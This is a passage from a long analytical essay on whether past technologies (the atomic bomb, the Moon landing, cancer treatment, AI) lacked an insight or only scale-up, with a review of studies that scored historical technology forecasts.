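The next obstacle was obtaining enough uranium-235. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that slow neutrons split only this rare form, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. In April 1939 he told colleagues that separating enough of it was out of the question: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Bohr had identified a missing scale-up and assumed that no country would pay for it.

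Nobody had yet worked out properly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Frisch and Peierls, in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, pointed out that earlier discussions had overlooked a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235. In ordinary uranium mixed with water, a chain reaction would depend on slowed neutrons and take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7. The bomb would burst its casing and stop, with little more effect than ordinary explosive. Fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would achieve the same growth in four billionths of a second. They estimated the smallest explosive sphere as follows:

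1. A neutron travels an average distance of 1 ÷ (*N*σ) before hitting a nucleus. *N* is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre, and σ is the target area that each nucleus presents.
2. They took σ as 10⁻²³ square centimetres and the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre. This gives a distance of 2.6 centimetres.
3. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface. With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, the gains balance the losses at a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
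4. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

The true target area is about a third of their figure. Since the mass depends on the cube of the distance, this mistake alone made their answer about 30 times too small. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times their estimate. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still judges the analysis "fundamentally sound". Frisch and Peierls had proposed a plant of about 100,000 separating tubes that would produce 100 grams a day. It would need six days to make 600 grams and fifteen months to make 46 kilograms, so the correction called for a bigger plant but no new idea.

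The memorandum led the British government to set up a group of scientists code-named MAUD. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 was practicable. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the first material could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee had gone nearly as far as it could in the laboratory, and wrote that the need to work on a larger scale was "very apparent". It also admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a piece below the critical size would not explode.

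From this point the bomb was mainly a problem of scale. Two and a half years earlier it had still needed a discovery, and no amount of spending on accelerators would have helped. American officials made the same shift within months. In early 1940 the military had provided $6,000 for uranium research. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a National Academy of Sciences report in July 1941 disappointed Vannevar Bush, who was overseeing the work, but he received a draft of the British findings days later. By November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered it urgent to assess the chances of a bomb.

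The committee's diagnosis was more accurate than its figures. The uranium bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, about twenty months later than the committee had predicted. Its £5 million was about $20 million at the time, but American planners soon estimated $150 million for a plant with the same output. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion.

The project still needed some new ideas, despite its funding. Besides uranium, it produced plutonium for bombs, and in 1944 its scientists found that the planned design, which fired two pieces together in a gun, would not work with plutonium. They had to develop a way to compress a plutonium sphere with explosives. Because the government was funding both materials at once, it would still have had a uranium bomb if this method had failed.

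### What NASA told the White House

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Eight days later President Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". The American space agency, NASA, already had a plan for a Moon landing. In a report finished that February, included in NASA's document collection *Project Apollo*, a working group under George Low wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for safe flight to the Moon. The group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at an average cost of $700 million a year for ten years.

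Low's report, which people quote when they cite Apollo as a project that needed no breakthroughs, was for internal use. NASA was less reassuring when it answered the White House on 22 April, saying that a landing would require a large rocket, a new spacecraft and "major developments in advanced technology". It gave 1967 as a possible date for the first attempt and put the cost of its whole ten-year programme at $33.7 billion, against $22.3 billion without the acceleration. The two documents are compatible, since a development can be large and expensive without depending on an unknown principle.

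The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun gave Johnson the clearest reason for choosing the Moon. The Soviet Union was ahead in rockets, but a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' best. Neither side had such a rocket, so the Americans would not start far behind.

Engineers also had a threshold measure, the weight a rocket could send permanently away from the Earth. The figures below come from Low's report, except the last, which is from *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft.

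| Rocket | Expected | Payload leaving the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Agena | 1961 | 750 pounds |
| Atlas-Centaur | 1963 | 2,500 pounds |
| Saturn C-1 | 1964 | 5,000 pounds |
| Saturn C-2 | 1967 | More than 15,000 pounds |
| Needed for a landing | – | 60,000 to 80,000 pounds |

The gap was a factor of 80 or more, but Low's group could name two ways to close it. NASA could either launch six or seven Saturn C-2s and assemble or refuel the Moon ship in orbit, or build a much larger rocket around the F-1 engine, which was already in development.

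Planners knew less about how people would cope with the trip than about the rockets. Low's group named long weightlessness and radiation as the two most serious unknowns. No American had been weightless for more than about a minute. In March 1961 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, concluded that nobody could yet decide whether people would be able to go on early expeditions. Low's group listed the flights that would answer each question before engineers had to settle the design, and allowed for artificial gravity in case long weightlessness proved harmful. Its claim that no breakthrough was needed therefore rested partly on experiments that nobody had done.

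The astronauts landed in July 1969, within Low's range and two years after the date given to the White House. They used neither of the two methods in Low's plan. In October 1961, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, led by John Houbolt, proposed leaving the return ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down only a small lander (NASA, 1961). This greatly reduced the weight that had to leave the Earth. The February planners had not considered this good idea, though they might have reached the Moon without it at greater cost.

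The cost was much harder to predict than the date. Low's group estimated a total of $7 billion. NASA's outgoing head, Keith Glennan, had guessed $15 billion, and his successor, James Webb, told Congress in April 1961 that it would be $20 to 40 billion. The final cost was about $25 billion. Low's group was right about the date, but meeting it took more than three times the money the group had estimated.

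### Cancer and the missing laws

Apollo's success made its method attractive to people with other goals. In December 1969 campaigners for cancer research took out a newspaper advertisement addressed to President Nixon. It quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist, who believed that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. The advertisement suggested conquering cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976.

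Farber had some evidence for this. In the late 1940s he had used drugs to produce the first temporary recoveries in children with leukaemia, and by the late 1960s doctors were curing some children with the disease by combining drugs. He inferred that the same approach would work on other cancers if researchers tried enough drugs on enough patients.

Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, disagreed. He compared an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Low's group could calculate how much weight a landing required, but nobody in 1971 could work out what a cure required because nobody could say what made a cell cancerous.

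Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the government's research agency for the disease, rose from about $230 million that year to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. By 2009 the institute had spent about $100 billion. The table shows American deaths from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population.

| Year | Deaths per 100,000 people |
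|---|---|
| 1970 | About 199 |
| 1990 | About 216 |
| 2000 | About 200 |
| 2022 | About 142 |

Twenty years after the war on cancer began, the cancer death rate was higher than before, and it took about thirty years to return to its old level. It has since fallen by more than a quarter. Much of that fall came from people smoking less, and some from earlier detection. Doctors had strong evidence against cigarettes from the 1950s, so for lung cancer, which kills more people than any other cancer, the main obstacle was neither an unknown law of biology nor a shortage of research money.

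Farber was right about childhood leukaemia, the disease he knew best. About nine in ten children with its most common form now survive, largely thanks to better combinations and doses of drugs. Spiegelman was closer to the truth about most other cancers. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in the bird's own cells. Researchers later designed drugs against the proteins made by damaged versions of such genes. The first major success, imatinib, reached patients with one kind of leukaemia in 2001.

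The institute helped to fund much of this research, and so helped to produce some of the missing insight. But funding could not make discoveries arrive on schedule, and the 1976 deadline had no realistic chance of being met.

### Marks for the planners and their critics

| Forecaster | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | No known process will give useful atomic energy | Right | None | Blank |
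| Lawrence, 1933 | Better aim may be enough | Wrong | None | Blank |
| Landau and Szilard, 1934 | A reaction that multiplies neutrons is missing | Right | None | Blank |
| Bohr, April 1939 | A whole country's effort is missing | Right | Not in practice | Wrong |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | A factory is missing | Right | End of 1943 | Wrong by about 20 months |
| Low's group, 1961 | Only development is missing | Right | 1968 to 1971 | Right |
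| Farber and fellow campaigners, 1969 | Will, money and planning are missing | Mostly wrong | 1976 | Wrong |
| Spiegelman, about 1971 | The basic laws of cancer are missing | Mostly right | None | Blank |

Low's group forecast the date of the Moon landing correctly but got its cost wrong. The people who named a missing insight gave no dates, which was reasonable. Even Szilard, who knew more than anyone about what to look for, gave up the search in the month that Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission.

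### Three rules for spending research money

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in the journal Nature for judging when research is likely to solve a social problem. *Three rules for technological fixes*, a summary of their article, gives the wording:

1. The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine protects a child whoever gives it, while a method of teaching reading depends on the teacher, the school and the pupils.
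2. People must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists".

The third rule is the closest to a test of whether a problem needs scale or insight. The core does not have to come from science. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes the pair on vaccination, which began more than two centuries ago with trial and error guided by folk wisdom and has been improved by researchers ever since. The table applies the rules to each programme as it stood when the government committed its money.

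| Programme | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Met | Met | Met |
| Childhood leukaemia, 1971 | Met | Met | Met |
| Cancer as a whole, 1971 | Not met | Partly met | Not met |

Three of the rows fit. Large rockets and drug combinations already worked to some extent, and more money improved them. Cancer as a whole had no common treatment to improve, and preventing it depended on habits as well as technology. Cancer as a whole also only partly meets the second rule, because death rates are a clear measure but survival times are not. If a doctor finds a tumour two years earlier, the patient's recorded survival rises by two years, even if the patient dies on the same day as they would have otherwise.

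The atomic bomb is an exception to the third rule. The physicist Alvin Weinberg later treated the Manhattan Project as the model of a technological fix, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), yet it began without a technical core. In 1941 nobody had made a bomb or even a working chain reaction. Physicists instead had measured quantities and a theory for calculating a critical mass from them, which took the place of a technical core. The third rule is therefore too strict when people can do the calculations for something they have not yet built. Biologists in 1971 could not do that kind of calculation for cancer.

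Sarewitz and Nelson wrote long after these programmes ended, so their rules fit the programmes partly because of hindsight. Still, a planner in 1971 could have applied the third rule by listing the cancers that drugs already cured. That short list would have predicted the results better than the comparison with Apollo did.

### Who gets the money

Governments did not pick these programmes at random, as they would in a real experiment. Officials funded the bomb only after physicists had counted the neutrons released by fission and estimated the critical mass and the cost of a plant. Kennedy asked for a contest that the United States could win, and NASA had already chosen the Moon landing as its long-range goal in 1959. The bomb and Moon programmes succeeded partly because people had judged them ready. Their success is evidence that those judgements were good, but it is weak evidence that money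 would solve a problem specialists think is not ready.

A fairer sample would include well-funded failures, which people remember less often. One is the US government's grant to Samuel Langley for a piloted aeroplane. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States also spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft and never flew one. The National Ignition Facility did succeed, but about twelve years late. The sample would also need projects that nobody funded because experts thought an idea was missing, though there is usually no result to check the experts' judgement against.

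The war on cancer is the most informative of the three because Congress paid for it over the objections of scientists who said the field was not ready, and they turned out to be mostly right.

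## Large collections of scored forecasts

Powered flight, fusion and the atomic bomb attract historians partly because some of the forecasts about them were spectacularly wrong. Duller mistakes are usually forgotten. Hardly anybody remembers, for example, that *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, listed months-long human hibernation among the innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

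In an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser describes how people usually argue about long-range forecasting. Those who think it works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and sceptics list a few that failed badly. Both lists suffer from *selection bias*, because the people who made them knew how the forecasts had turned out. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by collecting every forecast in a set of old documents and scoring all those they could check.

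### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener numbered their forecasts from 1 to 100, which made them easy to score. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports the ratings of eight experts from different sciences, who independently scored each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still come true, and a 4 or 5 one that was wrong or absurd. A forecast counted as right if its average rating was 2 or lower.

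About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. About 80% passed in computing and communications, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields. The experts gave some of their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts received at home. They gave their worst marks to hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

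Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning a probability between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that they gave each item on the main list more than 83%, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

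Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, later scored the same list alone and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. So the score does not depend much on Albright's panel, but a more generous scorer could have counted the near misses and reached 74%.

### Experts and trend lines

The Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Defense Department, replaced the panel with analysts who looked up whether and when each event happened. The group allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

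Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of the nine forecast features they recorded had a significant effect on accuracy, the forecasting method and the time horizon. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate, but expert forecasts produced the largest number of events that happened at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

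This first project had 310 checked forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how Carie Mullins, one of its researchers, enlarged the sample in 2012. Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to check, and found enough evidence to determine whether 1,055 came true. Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

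Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used 16 documents from 1964 to 2000 on technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. Analysts settled 435 of the 761 forecasts they could assess, and Mullins dropped 12 extreme cases. The table leaves out two methods with very few forecasts.

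| Method | Forecasts | Happened within the allowed window | Happened at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

The experts ranked last at predicting both when the event would happen and whether it would happen at all. The earlier finding that experts are better at predicting whether an event will happen therefore did not hold in the second sample.

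We can't conclude much about experts in general from either result. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts that the analysts resolved came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the bottom row mostly describes one group of people. Half of the forecasts from numerical trends came from a United Nations report on city and country populations, which are far easier to predict than inventions. Another 28 came from a NASA report, and an unusually high number of them, 19, were successes. Without the NASA report, the success rate for numerical trends falls from about 48% to 37%, roughly the same as for models.

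Mullins also reported that every method beat an uninformed guess, but her test could not show this. She tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and if it was not, she counted it as better. By her calculation, a guess would succeed 21% of the time, while experts succeeded 17% of the time. But she calculated the 21% by assuming that every event would happen within 59 years, and 44% of the forecast events in her sample had not happened. A real guesser would have scored well below 21%, so the experts may have done better than guessing.

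Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was not related. These results need not conflict with the history of flight, in which people who had tested machines did much better than Newcomb at saying what was missing, because Wise scored predictions of what would happen.

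### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Working at the US Army Research Laboratory, they took 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any developed country had tested and qualified a complete system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

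The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap between computing and everything else.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of 11 years or more. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a weapon that arrived ten years early as a success, but the Tauri Group's rule could count it as a failure. The choice of source documents also matters, since Mullins used the Tauri rule in 2018 and found that about 36% of long-range forecasts succeeded. Kott and Perconti also note that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 and that nobody had predicted.

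### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treats every forecast as a claim that an event will first happen in about a certain year, which leads to odd results. For example, a 1970 forecast that a machine would exist in 2000 counts as wrong if the machine appeared in 1985, because it had to first appear between 1991 and 2009.

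His wider objections apply to all these studies. Many forecasts are too vague to score. The 1964 report predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 and that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a marker can read either phrase almost any way. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether being right half the time was good or bad. There is also usually no baseline for the scores. A forecaster who predicts only easy things will look accurate, and none of the studies recorded what ordinary educated people, or a simple extrapolation of the trend, would have predicted at the time. The forecasters did not choose their methods at random, so an apparent difference between methods may come from a difference between the subjects they were forecasting, as with the United Nations report.

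Missing evidence adds another bias. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this result covers only events that have happened, because the rest have no error in years to calculate. It leaves out about 187 of the 423 forecasts, many of them for things that people are still waiting for. A 1970 forecast of fusion power by 2000 would be left out in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the missed deadlines for fusion and self-driving cars are untypical.

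### Did steady trends make the difference?

Albright attributed the high score for computing to steady trends in computer performance and cost that were already visible in 1967. A forecaster can extend such a trend without knowing what will keep it going.

Some evidence supports Albright. Trend methods did best in the Tauri Group's studies, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not show why. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a study that compared formulas for predicting technological progress. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, came close. The errors grew steadily with how far ahead the forecast was.

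Weapons fit Albright's explanation poorly. In the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Kott shows that a combined measure of the performance of direct-fire weapons, which are aimed at a target in view, has grown regularly for 700 years. Yet in his study with Perconti, statements about these weapons had the lowest average score of all, 0.50. Several concerned lasers and electromagnetic guns, which work on different principles from earlier guns. A trend in performance does not show whether a new kind of weapon will arrive or what it will be.

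Relying on trends does not guarantee accuracy either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts by assuming that exponential progress will continue. The blogger Dan Luu graded his predictions and found 7% accurate, while Kurzweil's own figure, according to Hines, was 78%. With grades this far apart, it is hard to call his method reliable.

Trends therefore seem to help when the predicted outcome requires more of what the trend measures. Businesses already used computers in 1967, and computers had to become cheaper and better before every business would use them. Human hibernation had no trend to extend, because nobody could make a person hibernate even for an hour. If this is right, computing forecasts scored high partly because the obstacle for users was mostly a missing scale-up. The makers of computers also needed one new idea after another to keep the trend going.

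But Albright offered this explanation after seeing the scores. To test it properly, someone would need to rate how steady the trends were in each of the nine fields, using only data from before 1967, and then compare those ratings with the scores.

### The diagnoses that the scorers threw away

None of these studies is known to have recorded whether a forecaster thought an insight or a scale-up was missing. The Tauri Group's nine features included the method, the length of the forecast, the field, and the maturity and complexity of the technology. Maturity is the closest to this distinction, since an early-stage technology is more likely to lack an insight, and it had no significant effect on accuracy. But a technology can be immature only because nobody has funded it, so maturity is a poor substitute for the forecaster's judgment of what was missing.

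In two of the studies, researchers removed material that would have helped answer this question. Kott and Perconti explain that a source might say a technology was possible by 2020 "if sufficient progress is made in research Z". They rewrote such statements to say that the technology would be available by 2020, which removed the forecaster's diagnosis, or the nearest thing to one. Mullins excluded forecasts about causes from the 2018 study, along with those too vague to assess. These decisions were sensible for scoring dates, but they left no way to check the forecasters' reasons.

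The evidence survives in the original documents. In Kott and Perconti's list, for example, the novelist Ralph Peters described an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. O'Hanlon based his forecasts on an analysis of the science behind each technology, so a reader could consult his book and record what he thought the gun lacked.

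The finding about "whether" and "when" doesn't show that forecasters could tell a missing insight from a missing scale-up. A forecaster may expect more money for a known method to bring about an event, and be right that it happens even though a new method caused it. For example, anyone who expected computers to predict protein shapes by 2020 would have been right because of AlphaFold, even if they thought faster simulation would make it possible.

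### Two studies that worked backwards

Two American studies of the 1960s started from working technologies and traced what had gone into them. Project Hindsight, run by the Defense Department, examined 20 weapons systems. Teams of scientists and engineers looked back about twenty years for the research and development "events" that had made each system better than its predecessor. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who reported the results, counted about 700 events. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, including 0.3% that was basic research with no military purpose. They also found that large improvements usually came from many modest advances combined.

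The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored the reply, a 1968 study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). TRACES followed five innovations back about fifty years: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and the chemistry technique of matrix isolation. Of about 340 events in those histories, roughly 70% were basic research, 20% were research with a practical aim, and 10% were development.

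The two teams disagreed mainly because they looked back over different lengths of time. In TRACES, basic research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, mostly before Project Hindsight's starting point. For example, a history of the atomic bomb that starts in 1941 consists mainly of factories and design work, while one that starts in 1932 also includes the discovery of the neutron and of fission.

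The choice of cases also differed. Comparing a new weapon with its predecessor mainly shows advances in engineering, because the new weapon inherits most of its science. The five innovations in TRACES were new kinds of thing, and the study's sponsor had a reason to prefer examples with origins in science. The Defense Department had a reason to ask whether its own projects gave value for money.

Both studies counted events without identifying which ones were necessary, and a single discovery may matter more than a hundred improvements. Basic research is also not the same as insight. The Wrights' twisting wings and Kay's flying shuttle were insights that owed little to science, and Project Hindsight would have classed them as technology. The 91% of events it classed that way therefore do not show that the weapons had needed only money and ordinary engineering. Both studies also started from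 successes, so they missed any projects where money or research had achieved nothing.

### A study that would answer the question

A study of diagnosis could borrow from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the average expert did slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same. Tetlock could make this comparison because he gave experts fixed answers to choose from, so he knew how often a random choice would be right. A question about a missing insight, scale-up or outside ingredient can have fixed answers too. The study would work like this:

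1. Choose a set of old documents and list every technology in them that did not yet work, including those that still don't.
2. Have one group of readers copy out what each forecaster said was missing, with all conditions attached, and classify it. They should see only text written before the outcome.
3. Have a second group, who have not seen the forecasts, decide what was in fact missing, using swap tests where possible.
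4. Leave the mark blank where the funding never came or the technology still does not work, and report how many blanks there are.
5. Compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as always answering "scale-up".

About 50 technologies would usually be enough to show that forecasters who were right 70% of the time had done better than the simple rule, if the rule were right half the time. The forecasts would have to concern different technologies, because ten people who make the same mistake about fusion provide little more evidence than one. Mullins could determine the outcome of only 57% of her forecasts, and causes are harder to establish than dates, so the researchers would probably need to start with well over a hundred technologies.

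Forecasts that can't be scored yet would be the hardest part. A missing insight often stays missing for decades, and until somebody finds it, nobody can confirm that the technology needed one. Technologies that needed only a scale-up would be scored sooner and make up too much of the sample, so forecasters who always ask for more money would look more accurate than they are. The best remedy is to start with old documents, because after sixty years most of the innovations forecast in 1964 and 1967 have either arrived or had plenty of time to.

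## What AI researchers said was missing, from 1950 to 2026

The people who scored large collections of forecasts discarded what each forecaster thought was missing. For artificial intelligence (AI), much of that evidence survives, because the field's founders and critics argued in print for decades about whether it needed better programs, faster machines or a new idea. A scorer can now check their arguments against the history of *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, which began to beat other methods around 2012 and led to today's language models. That tests only their views on what it took to get this far. Researchers still disagree about what is missing for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can.

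### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", and his estimate of the work involved went like this:

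1. A program of about 10⁹ binary digits should be enough. That is half the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.
2. Turing himself wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day.
3. Sixty people working every day for fifty years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10⁹.

Turing thought that computers probably did not need to be any faster, because some of their parts already worked a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wanted a quicker method than writing the whole program by hand, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals. He added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, as developers who train neural networks today largely are.

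In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of Turing's test with five-minute conversations. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, so both models met Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he predicted. The Llama model has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each fill about 6,500 times the storage Turing expected. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer doing 1,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of machines in 1950, would need about 10¹⁵ years to do that many. Somebody may yet fit a successful program into much less storage. Turing was clearly wrong about the speed needed, but he was right that the machine would have to learn.

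### The founders' short road

Most early AI programs searched through possible steps according to rules that people had written. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines already thought, learned and created, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, though it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

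Muehlhauser (2016) read many AI forecasts in their original sources. Few forecasters said what was missing. Minsky came closest in 1961, when he said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought the same approach would produce a baby's intelligence with many times the money, and a Newton's with a little more. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good thought the field needed an insight first and then a scale-up, which is close to the order in which deep learning developed, but his date was decades too early.

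Two of the best-known forecasts from this period need to be scored with care. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations, so a scorer should leave the forecast out.

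Not all researchers agreed with the founders. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a survey about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Those who said within 20 years were wrong. The survey did not record what the respondents thought was missing.

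### Money for the old method

In the 1980s, companies gave the founders' approach a well-funded trial by building *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, reproduces a rule from the medical program Mycin, which infers a likely bacterium from the type of infection, where doctors took the sample and the probable point of entry. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that a program for configuring computer orders saved it $40 million a year.

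Expert systems did useful work in narrow fields but did not develop into anything more general. By 1984 Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank were saying that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances needed new breakthroughs. The old method had failed to produce general intelligence even with new resources, which is one half of a swap test. Minsky had also changed his diagnosis from a missing scale-up to a missing insight.

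### Two early critics

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave the most accurate early diagnosis. In a 1961 panel discussion, he said a computer can imitate a brain only if somebody can describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages needed a machine in which groups of components did each job together and no single component had a simple job. He said designing one might need "very penetrating insights".

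A neural network works much as Shannon described, with each ability spread over many of its parameters. In 1963 he noted that the brain had some ten billion nerve cells (the modern count is 86 billion), while simulated networks had at most a few thousand. He said that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them, and he expected nothing spectacular from this research for a decade or two unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough. Shannon saw that both ideas and scale were missing, though he had been too hopeful in 1961 about the hardware, which he thought would probably be ready within a decade.

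The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known attack on the founders in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND. He argued against the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If they did, researchers could get from simple tasks to hard ones by writing bigger programs. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could handle only two. He thought the others depended on human forms of information processing, such as tolerating ambiguity, and had to await computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example.

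Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how a program could do something as evidence that no program could. Papert also mocked the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. He was right on these points. Robots now play table tennis at amateur level, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching, an approach that Dreyfus had thought inadequate for chess.

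On the main question, Dreyfus did better. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers, but after reading the 1965 report he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He notes that Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant that a computer programmed in the usual way could not. The claim about a new sort of computer is right if it is read as a claim about methods, though it is literally wrong because neural networks run on digital chips.

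Muehlhauser also asks what he would have believed at the time. He guesses that 15 hours of study, mostly with optimists like Simon and Minsky, might have persuaded him of their view, while 40 hours would have brought him closer to Shannon's. He admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the British government's research council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid dynamics, to assess AI research. He spent two months on the assessment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) blamed many of the field's disappointments on the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possible combinations grows as a problem gets larger.

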